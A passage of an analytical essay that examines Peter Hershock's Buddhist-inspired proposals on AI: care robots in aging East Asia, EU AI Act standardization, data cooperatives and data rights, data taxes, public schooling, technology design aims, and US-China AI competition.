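The Tzu Chi Foundation, a Buddhist charity founded in Taiwan, held a two-day forum in Hong Kong in 2025 on "Technology for Goodness." In *Is the AI Future Here?*, Hershock describes an AI agent demonstrated there that chats with people at large conferences and arranges useful meetings for them. He found it impressive and depressing, because it looked like another step toward replacing human services. Several speakers then discussed such systems in the context of East Asia's aging population. By mid-century, more than 40 percent of the region's people will probably be over 60.

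An American who hears about care robots may think of employers cutting jobs to raise profits. In East Asia, according to Hershock, people see robots as a way to fill jobs for which there will be no workers. They ask whether a robot can care for old people in ways that fit their culture, whether it will seem empathetic, and whether it can protect them from the mental and emotional decline that comes with isolation.

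This may be less a conflict of values than it first appears. Americans and East Asians can care equally about old people and about jobs and still judge a robot differently, because one society has a worse labor shortage. That supports Hershock's case in one respect, since a rule written with only American conditions in mind could do harm in Taiwan. It also suggests that some cross-cultural disagreements will shrink once people explain their circumstances, even if no one changes their values.

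The forum is weaker evidence of what East Asians think. The speakers were Tzu Chi board members, many of them retired from the technology business, along with executives, entrepreneurs, investors, policymakers, media specialists and a few academics. Hershock's list includes no care workers. Many families in Hong Kong and Taiwan employ migrant women to look after elderly relatives, and these women could well lose their jobs to care robots. One speaker came from Tencent, which Hershock elsewhere lists among the leaders of the attention economy. Another, a former Huawei vice president, presented the six Buddhist perfections as benchmarks for "human-centered" AI. Hershock proposes the same benchmarks but rejects the "human-centered" label, so the talk shows how easily a company can adopt the language of a tradition.

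The optimism extended beyond executives. According to a figure Hershock cites, 78 percent of Chinese people expect AI to benefit society, whereas about three-quarters of Americans do not. But general optimism about AI is a poor guide to who should care for an elderly parent. Religious communities may also have little influence over the technology. Travagnin (2026), in *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?*, finds that Buddhists are mostly end users of AI and have put far less effort into shaping it.

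Hershock also took from the forum the idea that aligning AI is like raising children. Parents guide and correct a child, who gradually picks up their sense of how to behave. He contrasts this with a "now typical approach" of coding fixed moral rules into machines. The contrast is out of date, because developers of large language models already rely heavily on examples and feedback. The computer scientist De Kai, whom Georgetown University quotes as asking the public "how's your parenting?", makes a similar comparison in his book *Raising AI*.

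The comparison to raising children is useful because it implies that ordinary users are partly responsible for what AI learns. It fits less well with how companies build AI, because one company can train a model that millions of families use, even though those families raise their children in different ways. Parents also disagree about how to raise children, so the comparison leaves open whose values the model should learn.

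Hershock was struck by how little the forum resembled Western debates about human extinction. Younas argues that many traditions tell of powerful beings who arrive without destroying humanity. Such stories may influence how people respond to a new technology, but they are not evidence that it is safe. Deliberation across cultures can help people choose their aims, but they still need technical testing to find out what a system will do.

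### Do Europe's standards bodies decide questions of value?

The European Union is now writing technical standards to support its AI Act, so it is a good place to test Hershock's argument. The Act sets general requirements for "high-risk" systems, and the private standards organizations CEN and CENELEC work out the details. The European Commission explained in its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry that it reviews each finished standard and can cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Once a standard is cited, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

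CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first of these standards, which describes how AI providers should set up a quality management system. The standard took effect on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

To some extent, the European Union already follows the order Hershock recommends. Its elected legislators decided which uses of AI to allow before anyone finished a standard. They banned some kinds of social scoring, and the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material. They allowed lenders to score borrowers with AI but classed the practice as high-risk. EN 18286 does not change any of these decisions.

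The European Commission also considered whether an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, could serve the same purpose, but found it unsuitable, partly because its concept of risk was fundamentally different from the Act's. The Commission put the law ahead of the technical standard, as Hershock would want. But the case also supports his suspicion of standards, because even a document about quality management contained a view of what counts as a risk.

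Legislators leave other choices open. The Council of the EU (2026) text of the amending law describes the Act as improving the internal market and promoting "human-centric and trustworthy AI" while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. That description does not settle how much bias testing is enough when more testing costs more money. Under the Commission's checklist, standards should be worded to leave no room for arbitrary choices, so their drafters often have to make the choices that legislators left open.

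Outsiders cannot easily find out who drafts the EU's AI standards. The European Commission calls standardization a private, "market driven and consensus-based" activity, and says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard satisfies the law. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission replied that, according to a questionnaire, more than half of the experts are academics, independents or people from civil society and public authorities. Both claims are hard to check from outside because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. In November 2026, the Ombudsman called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

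Groups representing consumers, trade unions, small businesses and environmental interests take part with EU funding. The small-business group leads the working group responsible for the quality management standard, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* says that the consumer group ANEC contributed to it from the beginning. This arrangement gives consumers an advocate whether or not the other members want to learn from her, though Hershock might call it mere variety. None of the four groups represents an ethical tradition, or people outside Europe who may use products built to these standards.

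The objection that deliberation is too slow for AI also applies to technical standards, which have been slow in Europe. CEN and CENELEC set up their AI committee in 2021, and it took five years to approve its first standard for the EU AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which gained speed by narrowing participation. The European Union then postponed the duties for high-risk systems, citing the late standards as one reason. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

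Deliberation among cultures and generations would almost certainly take longer still, and might not finish before the ethical singularity that Hershock fears, so his approach needs rules for the meantime. Europe's delay lets companies supply high-risk systems before the postponed duties apply, so waiting favors those who want to go ahead. A legislature could instead prohibit uses that would be hard to undo until it had decided whether to allow them. For instance, it could forbid lenders to use relatives' records in the meantime.

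## What does he propose that governments, schools and companies do?

Hershock wants to change who controls data altogether, which goes further than banning a single use of it, such as lenders' use of relatives' records. The last two chapters of *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (Hershock, 2021) discuss what he calls "course correction," first through data governance and then through education. His ideas about data have become specific enough for a legislature to debate. His advice to schools and companies is looser, and he says very little about who would enforce it.

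### Three rights over data

In *Beyond Digital Competition*, Hershock proposes three human rights over data. People would have a right to keep the data they generate, to control what others use it for, and to deposit it wherever they like for as long as they like. He regards the record of what a person notices and does as an extension of her that belongs to her as her body and genes do. Others could use it with permission but could not copy it or pass it on. He suggests that a United Nations declaration might formalize these rights.

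Hershock proposes that people join data cooperatives, because nobody has time to judge every request for their data. In AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#7 Peter Hershock*, he credits the idea to Alex Pentland of MIT and compares the cooperatives to credit unions. The host notes that Hershock had already proposed the model toward the end of his 2021 book. A cooperative would store its members' data in encrypted form and have a duty to act in their interests. A company that wanted to learn from the data would send its algorithm to the cooperative, which would inspect it, run it if the members' rules allowed, and release only aggregated results. Hershock calls this "algorithm passport control." A member could, for example, allow her data to be used only for medical research.

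Hershock intends the cooperatives to reconcile private control with open access. Any number of people can analyze the same data and produce more in the process, so he rejects the popular comparison of data to oil, which is used up when burned. He calls the world's data a "relational commons" that becomes richer as more people draw on it. National firewalls would waste much of the data's value. Splitting health records by country, for example, makes it harder for AI systems to track a new disease or help develop a vaccine.

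But cooperatives could turn away public health agencies as well as advertisers. If enough of them refused these agencies during an epidemic, cooperatives rather than governments would cause the fragmentation of the world's health data that Hershock wants to avoid. A legislature could require cooperatives to allow certain medical research, though members would then lose some control over how others use their data.

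It is also unclear who owns data that several people create. Two friends produce a conversation together, and one sister's genome reveals a good deal about the other's. Hershock believes relationships are more basic than individuals, so it is odd that he treats data much like a personal possession. His cooperatives would need a rule for cases where one friend consents and the other refuses.

European law already lets people take their data from one company to another by giving them a copy, but the first company may still have its own. The right Hershock proposes is stricter and harder to enforce, since a regulator would have to find copies that a company had good reason to hide.

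According to AI & Faith, Hershock thinks people have political leverage because AI systems cannot improve without people's data. This is largely true of video feeds, which have to keep up with users' tastes, but less so of systems that write software. Developers can train those on problems whose answers a computer can check, and on text they copied years ago. The rights he proposes would therefore restrain the attention economy more than the companies building the most capable AI.

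### Strikes and taxes

Hershock does not want people to wait for governments to act. On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, he proposed a "connectivity strike," which resembles a hunger strike in that people give something up and attach demands. The world's 200 million college students could stay off social media for a week, for instance, and demand that technology companies spend a tenth of their profits on the UN's Millennium Development Goals. (The UN replaced those goals with a new set in 2015.)

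A week-long strike by 200 million young adults would hurt a platform much more through lost advertising revenue than through missing data. Getting them to take part would be difficult, because each striker would lose touch with friends who stayed online. Hershock also concedes that people would tire of frequent strikes.

His more lasting measure is a tax on data extraction. He compares capturing attention to cutting down a forest, because the extraction itself does the damage. The relationships that people's attention had sustained begin to weaken, and they may not recover. He calls taxing companies "a good start," but he also considers an excise tax on heavy users, like those on alcohol and tobacco. He says that Vietnam charges people extra after 20 hours of video games in a week.

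He wants the tax to apply to all time people spend online, whatever the content. But in the same interview, he says social media holds Filipino families together when members work abroad. His tax would charge these families for keeping in touch, such as when a nurse in Dubai calls her children in Manila. A tax on what companies earn from personal data would avoid this and fall on the businesses he is worried about.

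One of his figures is also badly wrong. To show how much attention is at stake, he assumed that six billion people spend six hours a day online and that their time is worth $5 an hour. He arrived at about $40 trillion a day, but the correct product is $180 billion a day, or roughly $66 trillion a year. Even the corrected figure is a poor guide to what a tax could raise, because most people could not have sold those hours.

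### Schools as a public good

When Hershock wrote his May 2020 paper on the pandemic, nearly every student in the United States was finishing the school year online. He expected falling tax revenue to make educational technology very tempting to governments, and he thought they should resist it. He calls education a public good, meaning that a society provides it to meet collective needs and shared aims. Schools teach children how to live with people they did not choose. Adults can decide whether to risk joining an online group, but the law requires children to attend school, so society is responsible for what happens to them there.

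Hershock expects personalized schooling to widen inequality because companies make money by offering different products at different prices. He cites colleges that marketed themselves to poor people, single mothers and traumatized veterans, and ranking algorithms that distorted universities' priorities and helped push up tuition. He worries that companies would come to shape children's values as well as sell to their schools, though he does not object to all private money in education.

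This argument for public schooling fits poorly with the rest of Hershock's theory, in which governments compete with companies to direct what people notice and want. He acknowledges that some governments suppress political opposition or religious practice. In such a country, keeping companies out of the classroom would leave the government to direct what children notice and want. His argument therefore depends on whether parents and teachers can challenge what the government teaches.

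His market figures show why companies were interested in education, but they are thin evidence that companies were about to take it over. He reported that the world spent $157 billion on educational technology in 2018, or 5 percent of all education spending, and that this would reach $420 billion by 2025, which implies growth of about 15 percent a year. The forecast came from a January 2019 document on the website of ABS Capital, an investment firm, so it reflects what investors expected before the pandemic. Even $420 billion would have been only about 13 percent of what he says the world spent on education in 2018.

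His neuroscience is more doubtful. Mirror neurons are brain cells that respond both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Hershock argues that digital contact without live interaction doesn't activate this system, so mostly digital schooling will leave children with a deficit in social learning. The neuroscientist Gregory Hickok and others dispute whether mirror neurons explain how humans understand each other. Many experiments on people also used recorded videos of actions, which suggests that recordings do activate whatever system the researchers were measuring.

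Hershock gave a better reason on the podcast, where he described experiments in which babies calmed down when their mothers talked to them live over video but soon started crying again if the video was a recording. This suggests that live contact matters, even on a screen. On those grounds, a school could reasonably prefer a live online lesson to a recorded lecture. But the experiments provide little evidence about AI tutors that answer a child immediately, which are among the things Hershock fears most.

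His alternative was to hire more teachers, reduce class sizes, and have students divide their time between the classroom and outdoor or community service projects. He took this from the writer Naomi Klein, who proposed it as a way to maintain social distancing during the pandemic. That reason no longer applies, but the proposal still fits his view that children learn to live together by doing things together. According to AI & Faith, he also wants children to learn to be present through meditation, prayer or other means. He told the podcast that learning an instrument, a sport or a cuisine can also train attention.

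To show that the money exists, Hershock compared the $66 billion budget of the US Department of Education with $686 billion for the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. But states and local governments pay for most American schooling. By his own figures, the country was spending more than $696 billion on schools and $480 billion on higher education, well above the military and security total. Smaller classes would mostly be up to state legislatures and school boards, which can't move money out of the defense budget to pay for them.

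### What should companies build?

In his 2025 essay for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks from technology, Hershock gives four aims for technology. Designers should support intelligent human practices before offering services that supplement and eventually replace those practices. They should foster concentration instead of distraction, and help people pursue freedom of attention and intention. The last aim is to create settings where people work at "appreciative and contributory virtuosity," by which he roughly means skill in seeing the value of others and adding to it.

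The first aim is the easiest to apply. On the podcast, Hershock used memory as an example. Remembering is a practice in which we decide what is important, and people who leave it to their phones hand over part of that decision. A company could test whether people write better or worse without its writing assistant after six months of use, or measure whether its product interrupts people less. A comparable test for contributory virtuosity is hard to imagine.

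Some of these changes, such as moving hostile posts down X's feed, would probably cost little. Others, such as a chronological feed, would cost money because people would spend less time on the platform. Hershock does not explain why a company that sells advertising would accept that loss. A subscription business could adopt his aims more easily, but it too might lose customers who became skilled enough to manage without it.

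Hershock would also judge technology by what he calls relational equity, which he defines as "the open-ended pursuit of ever-greater qualities of inclusion." In his conversation with Theodoor Richard, he objected to approaches that compare individuals or groups and then compensate those who are worse off through no fault of their own. He considers such approaches better than indifference but no longer good enough.

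A school might give a deaf girl in an ordinary classroom AI captions and extra time in exams, so that she can follow lessons and get the grades she deserves. She could still spend every lunch alone. Relational equity would require the other students to change too, by taking turns when they talk and learning some sign language, until she can join in their jokes and they can benefit from her ideas. The captions help with this only if people keep talking to her and don't rely on the machine to include her.

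The school would still need comparisons to discover that she was being left out. They would also matter if her parents had to take the school to court, because a judge can order the school to provide captions but can't order anyone to be her friend. Relational equity is most useful as a reason for the school to do more than the law requires.

Hershock was also one of 58 signatories of *Beyond the attention economy, towards an ecology of attending* (Bombaerts, Hannes and colleagues, 2025), a manifesto on attention. The signatories support lawmakers' attempts to limit the harm that digital services do, such as a 2023 European Parliament resolution on addictive design, which called for companies to switch off attention-seeking features by default. They consider such measures important but "merely defensive," because they protect people's freedom to pursue their desires but don't address what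 those desires are. The signatories want technology that helps people recognize their dependence on one another, notice the moral assumptions they live by, and attend to suffering.

The manifesto's signatories present these aims as research questions and admit that "we do not really know" the answers. They ask researchers, policymakers and others to work on them together, and they doubt that even well-meant regulation will achieve its goals. The resolution they criticize gives legislators more immediate guidance. The most practical idea comes from one signatory, Mark Fortney, who argues that a right to attention should include public support for strengthening attention. That could mean paying for music lessons as well as restricting autoplay.

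### Who would meet, and who would decide?

Hershock has helped to create forums for discussing these questions. He directed the East-West Center's Humane AI Initiative, which the center describes as a series of international symposiums with accompanying working papers. The first symposium took place in Honolulu over four days in September 2019. The center's *Symposium on Humane Artificial Intelligence* invited applications from academics, scientists, businesspeople, policymakers, activists and artists. The aim was for participants to treat cultural differences as resources and to create shared values instead of choosing among supposedly universal ones.

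The center offered lodging and up to $800 for travel, which would have covered only part of the airfare for an activist from Nairobi. Each participant agreed to write three or four pages on how to proceed. This is a sensible way to begin a conversation, but the participants represented only themselves, and no government or company had agreed to use what they wrote.

The Buddhism & AI Initiative is for a narrower group. Religion News Service's *A new group of Buddhist technologists is working to shape the future* reports that the initiative launched publicly in August 2025 with initial funding from the Future of Life Institute, and that Hershock is on its core team. Its co-founder Chris Scammell, formerly chief operating officer of the AI safety company Conjecture, wants to get Buddhists "up to speed" on AI. The initiative began by mapping how Buddhism and AI already influence each other.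 It later announced courses for Buddhist communities and teachers, and plans to fund projects eventually.

Scammell admits that many Buddhists have little experience working with policy professionals. Juewei Shi, a Buddhist nun who once developed AI for Singapore's government, told Religion News Service that Buddhists have no equivalent of the Vatican. The lack of a central authority suits Hershock's preference for many voices, but makes it hard for anyone to negotiate on Buddhists' behalf.

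One way around this is to use forums that governments have already created. In January 2026, the center that Shi directs in Australia submitted Nan Tien Institute's *Buddhist Data Principles* (2026) to a UN working group on data governance. The UN General Assembly also established a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, where governments and others can compare their approaches. Every member state can take part, so it can represent the world much better than a symposium in Honolulu. But like the symposium, it cannot compel a state or a company to do anything.

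### What happens when someone refuses?

Hershock also leaves open how his proposals would be enforced. When asked about collective action on the podcast, he raised the question of who would collect his data tax and answered, "intergovernmental agency, government level, who knows?" He doesn't specify a penalty for a company that secretly copies a cooperative's data, or a procedure for dealing with a government that rejects the three rights. To accept those rights, China's government would have to give up its legal claim to the country's data.

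His vocabulary may partly explain the gap. In the May 2020 paper, he contrasts power, which gets results by shifting costs onto others, with strength, which produces results that everybody wants. Enforcement is power in this sense, because a fine imposes a cost on someone unwilling to pay it. He also told an East-West Center panel in 2021 that the intelligence revolution will improve the world "only if we become better humans first." But laws are most necessary before people become better, and they sometimes help. Many smokers quit after governments raised cigarette prices, without first having a change of heart.

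In *Beyond Digital Competition*, Hershock argues that the United States and China have good reason to cooperate because neither would benefit from winning their race. In one possible ending, which he calls "checkmate," the winner's system governs everyone. An American victory would probably spread populism and contempt for truth, and a Chinese one would spread state-engineered harmony. In the other, "stalemate," each country builds its own closed system. AI trained inside such a system would keep reinforcing its builders' original values, and the two societies would lose the shared experience they need to deal with problems like climate change.

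He proposes that they treat their relationship as an "infinite game," the writer James Carse's term for a game played to keep everyone playing and improve the play. Competition would continue, but mostly within countries, where companies and institutions would try out different uses of data and AI.

Both governments could accept all of this and still race, because each may prefer cooperation to rivalry but fear that the other will cheat. Hershock replies that strategists are wrong to model such choices as a single round, because the players and the stakes keep changing. Repetition does make cooperation easier, but largely because players expect cheating to be punished later, so they still need a way to detect it and respond. Hershock also accepts as "geopolitically accurate" an account of the race in which a country that gets far enough ahead could lock out the others, perhaps irreversibly.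 But a government that believes this has no reason to count on a later round in which cheating could be punished.

Hershock grants that his plan may be naive and compares its chances to those of an ice cube in hell, though he adds that enough ice might change hell's climate. A group of willing countries could start without agreement from the United States or China. They could require any company that serves their residents to deal with data cooperatives, and fine or exclude those that refused. American and Chinese companies would have to choose between complying and losing those customers. This would use the kind of power Hershock distrusts, and it would not help people in China whose own government wanted their data.
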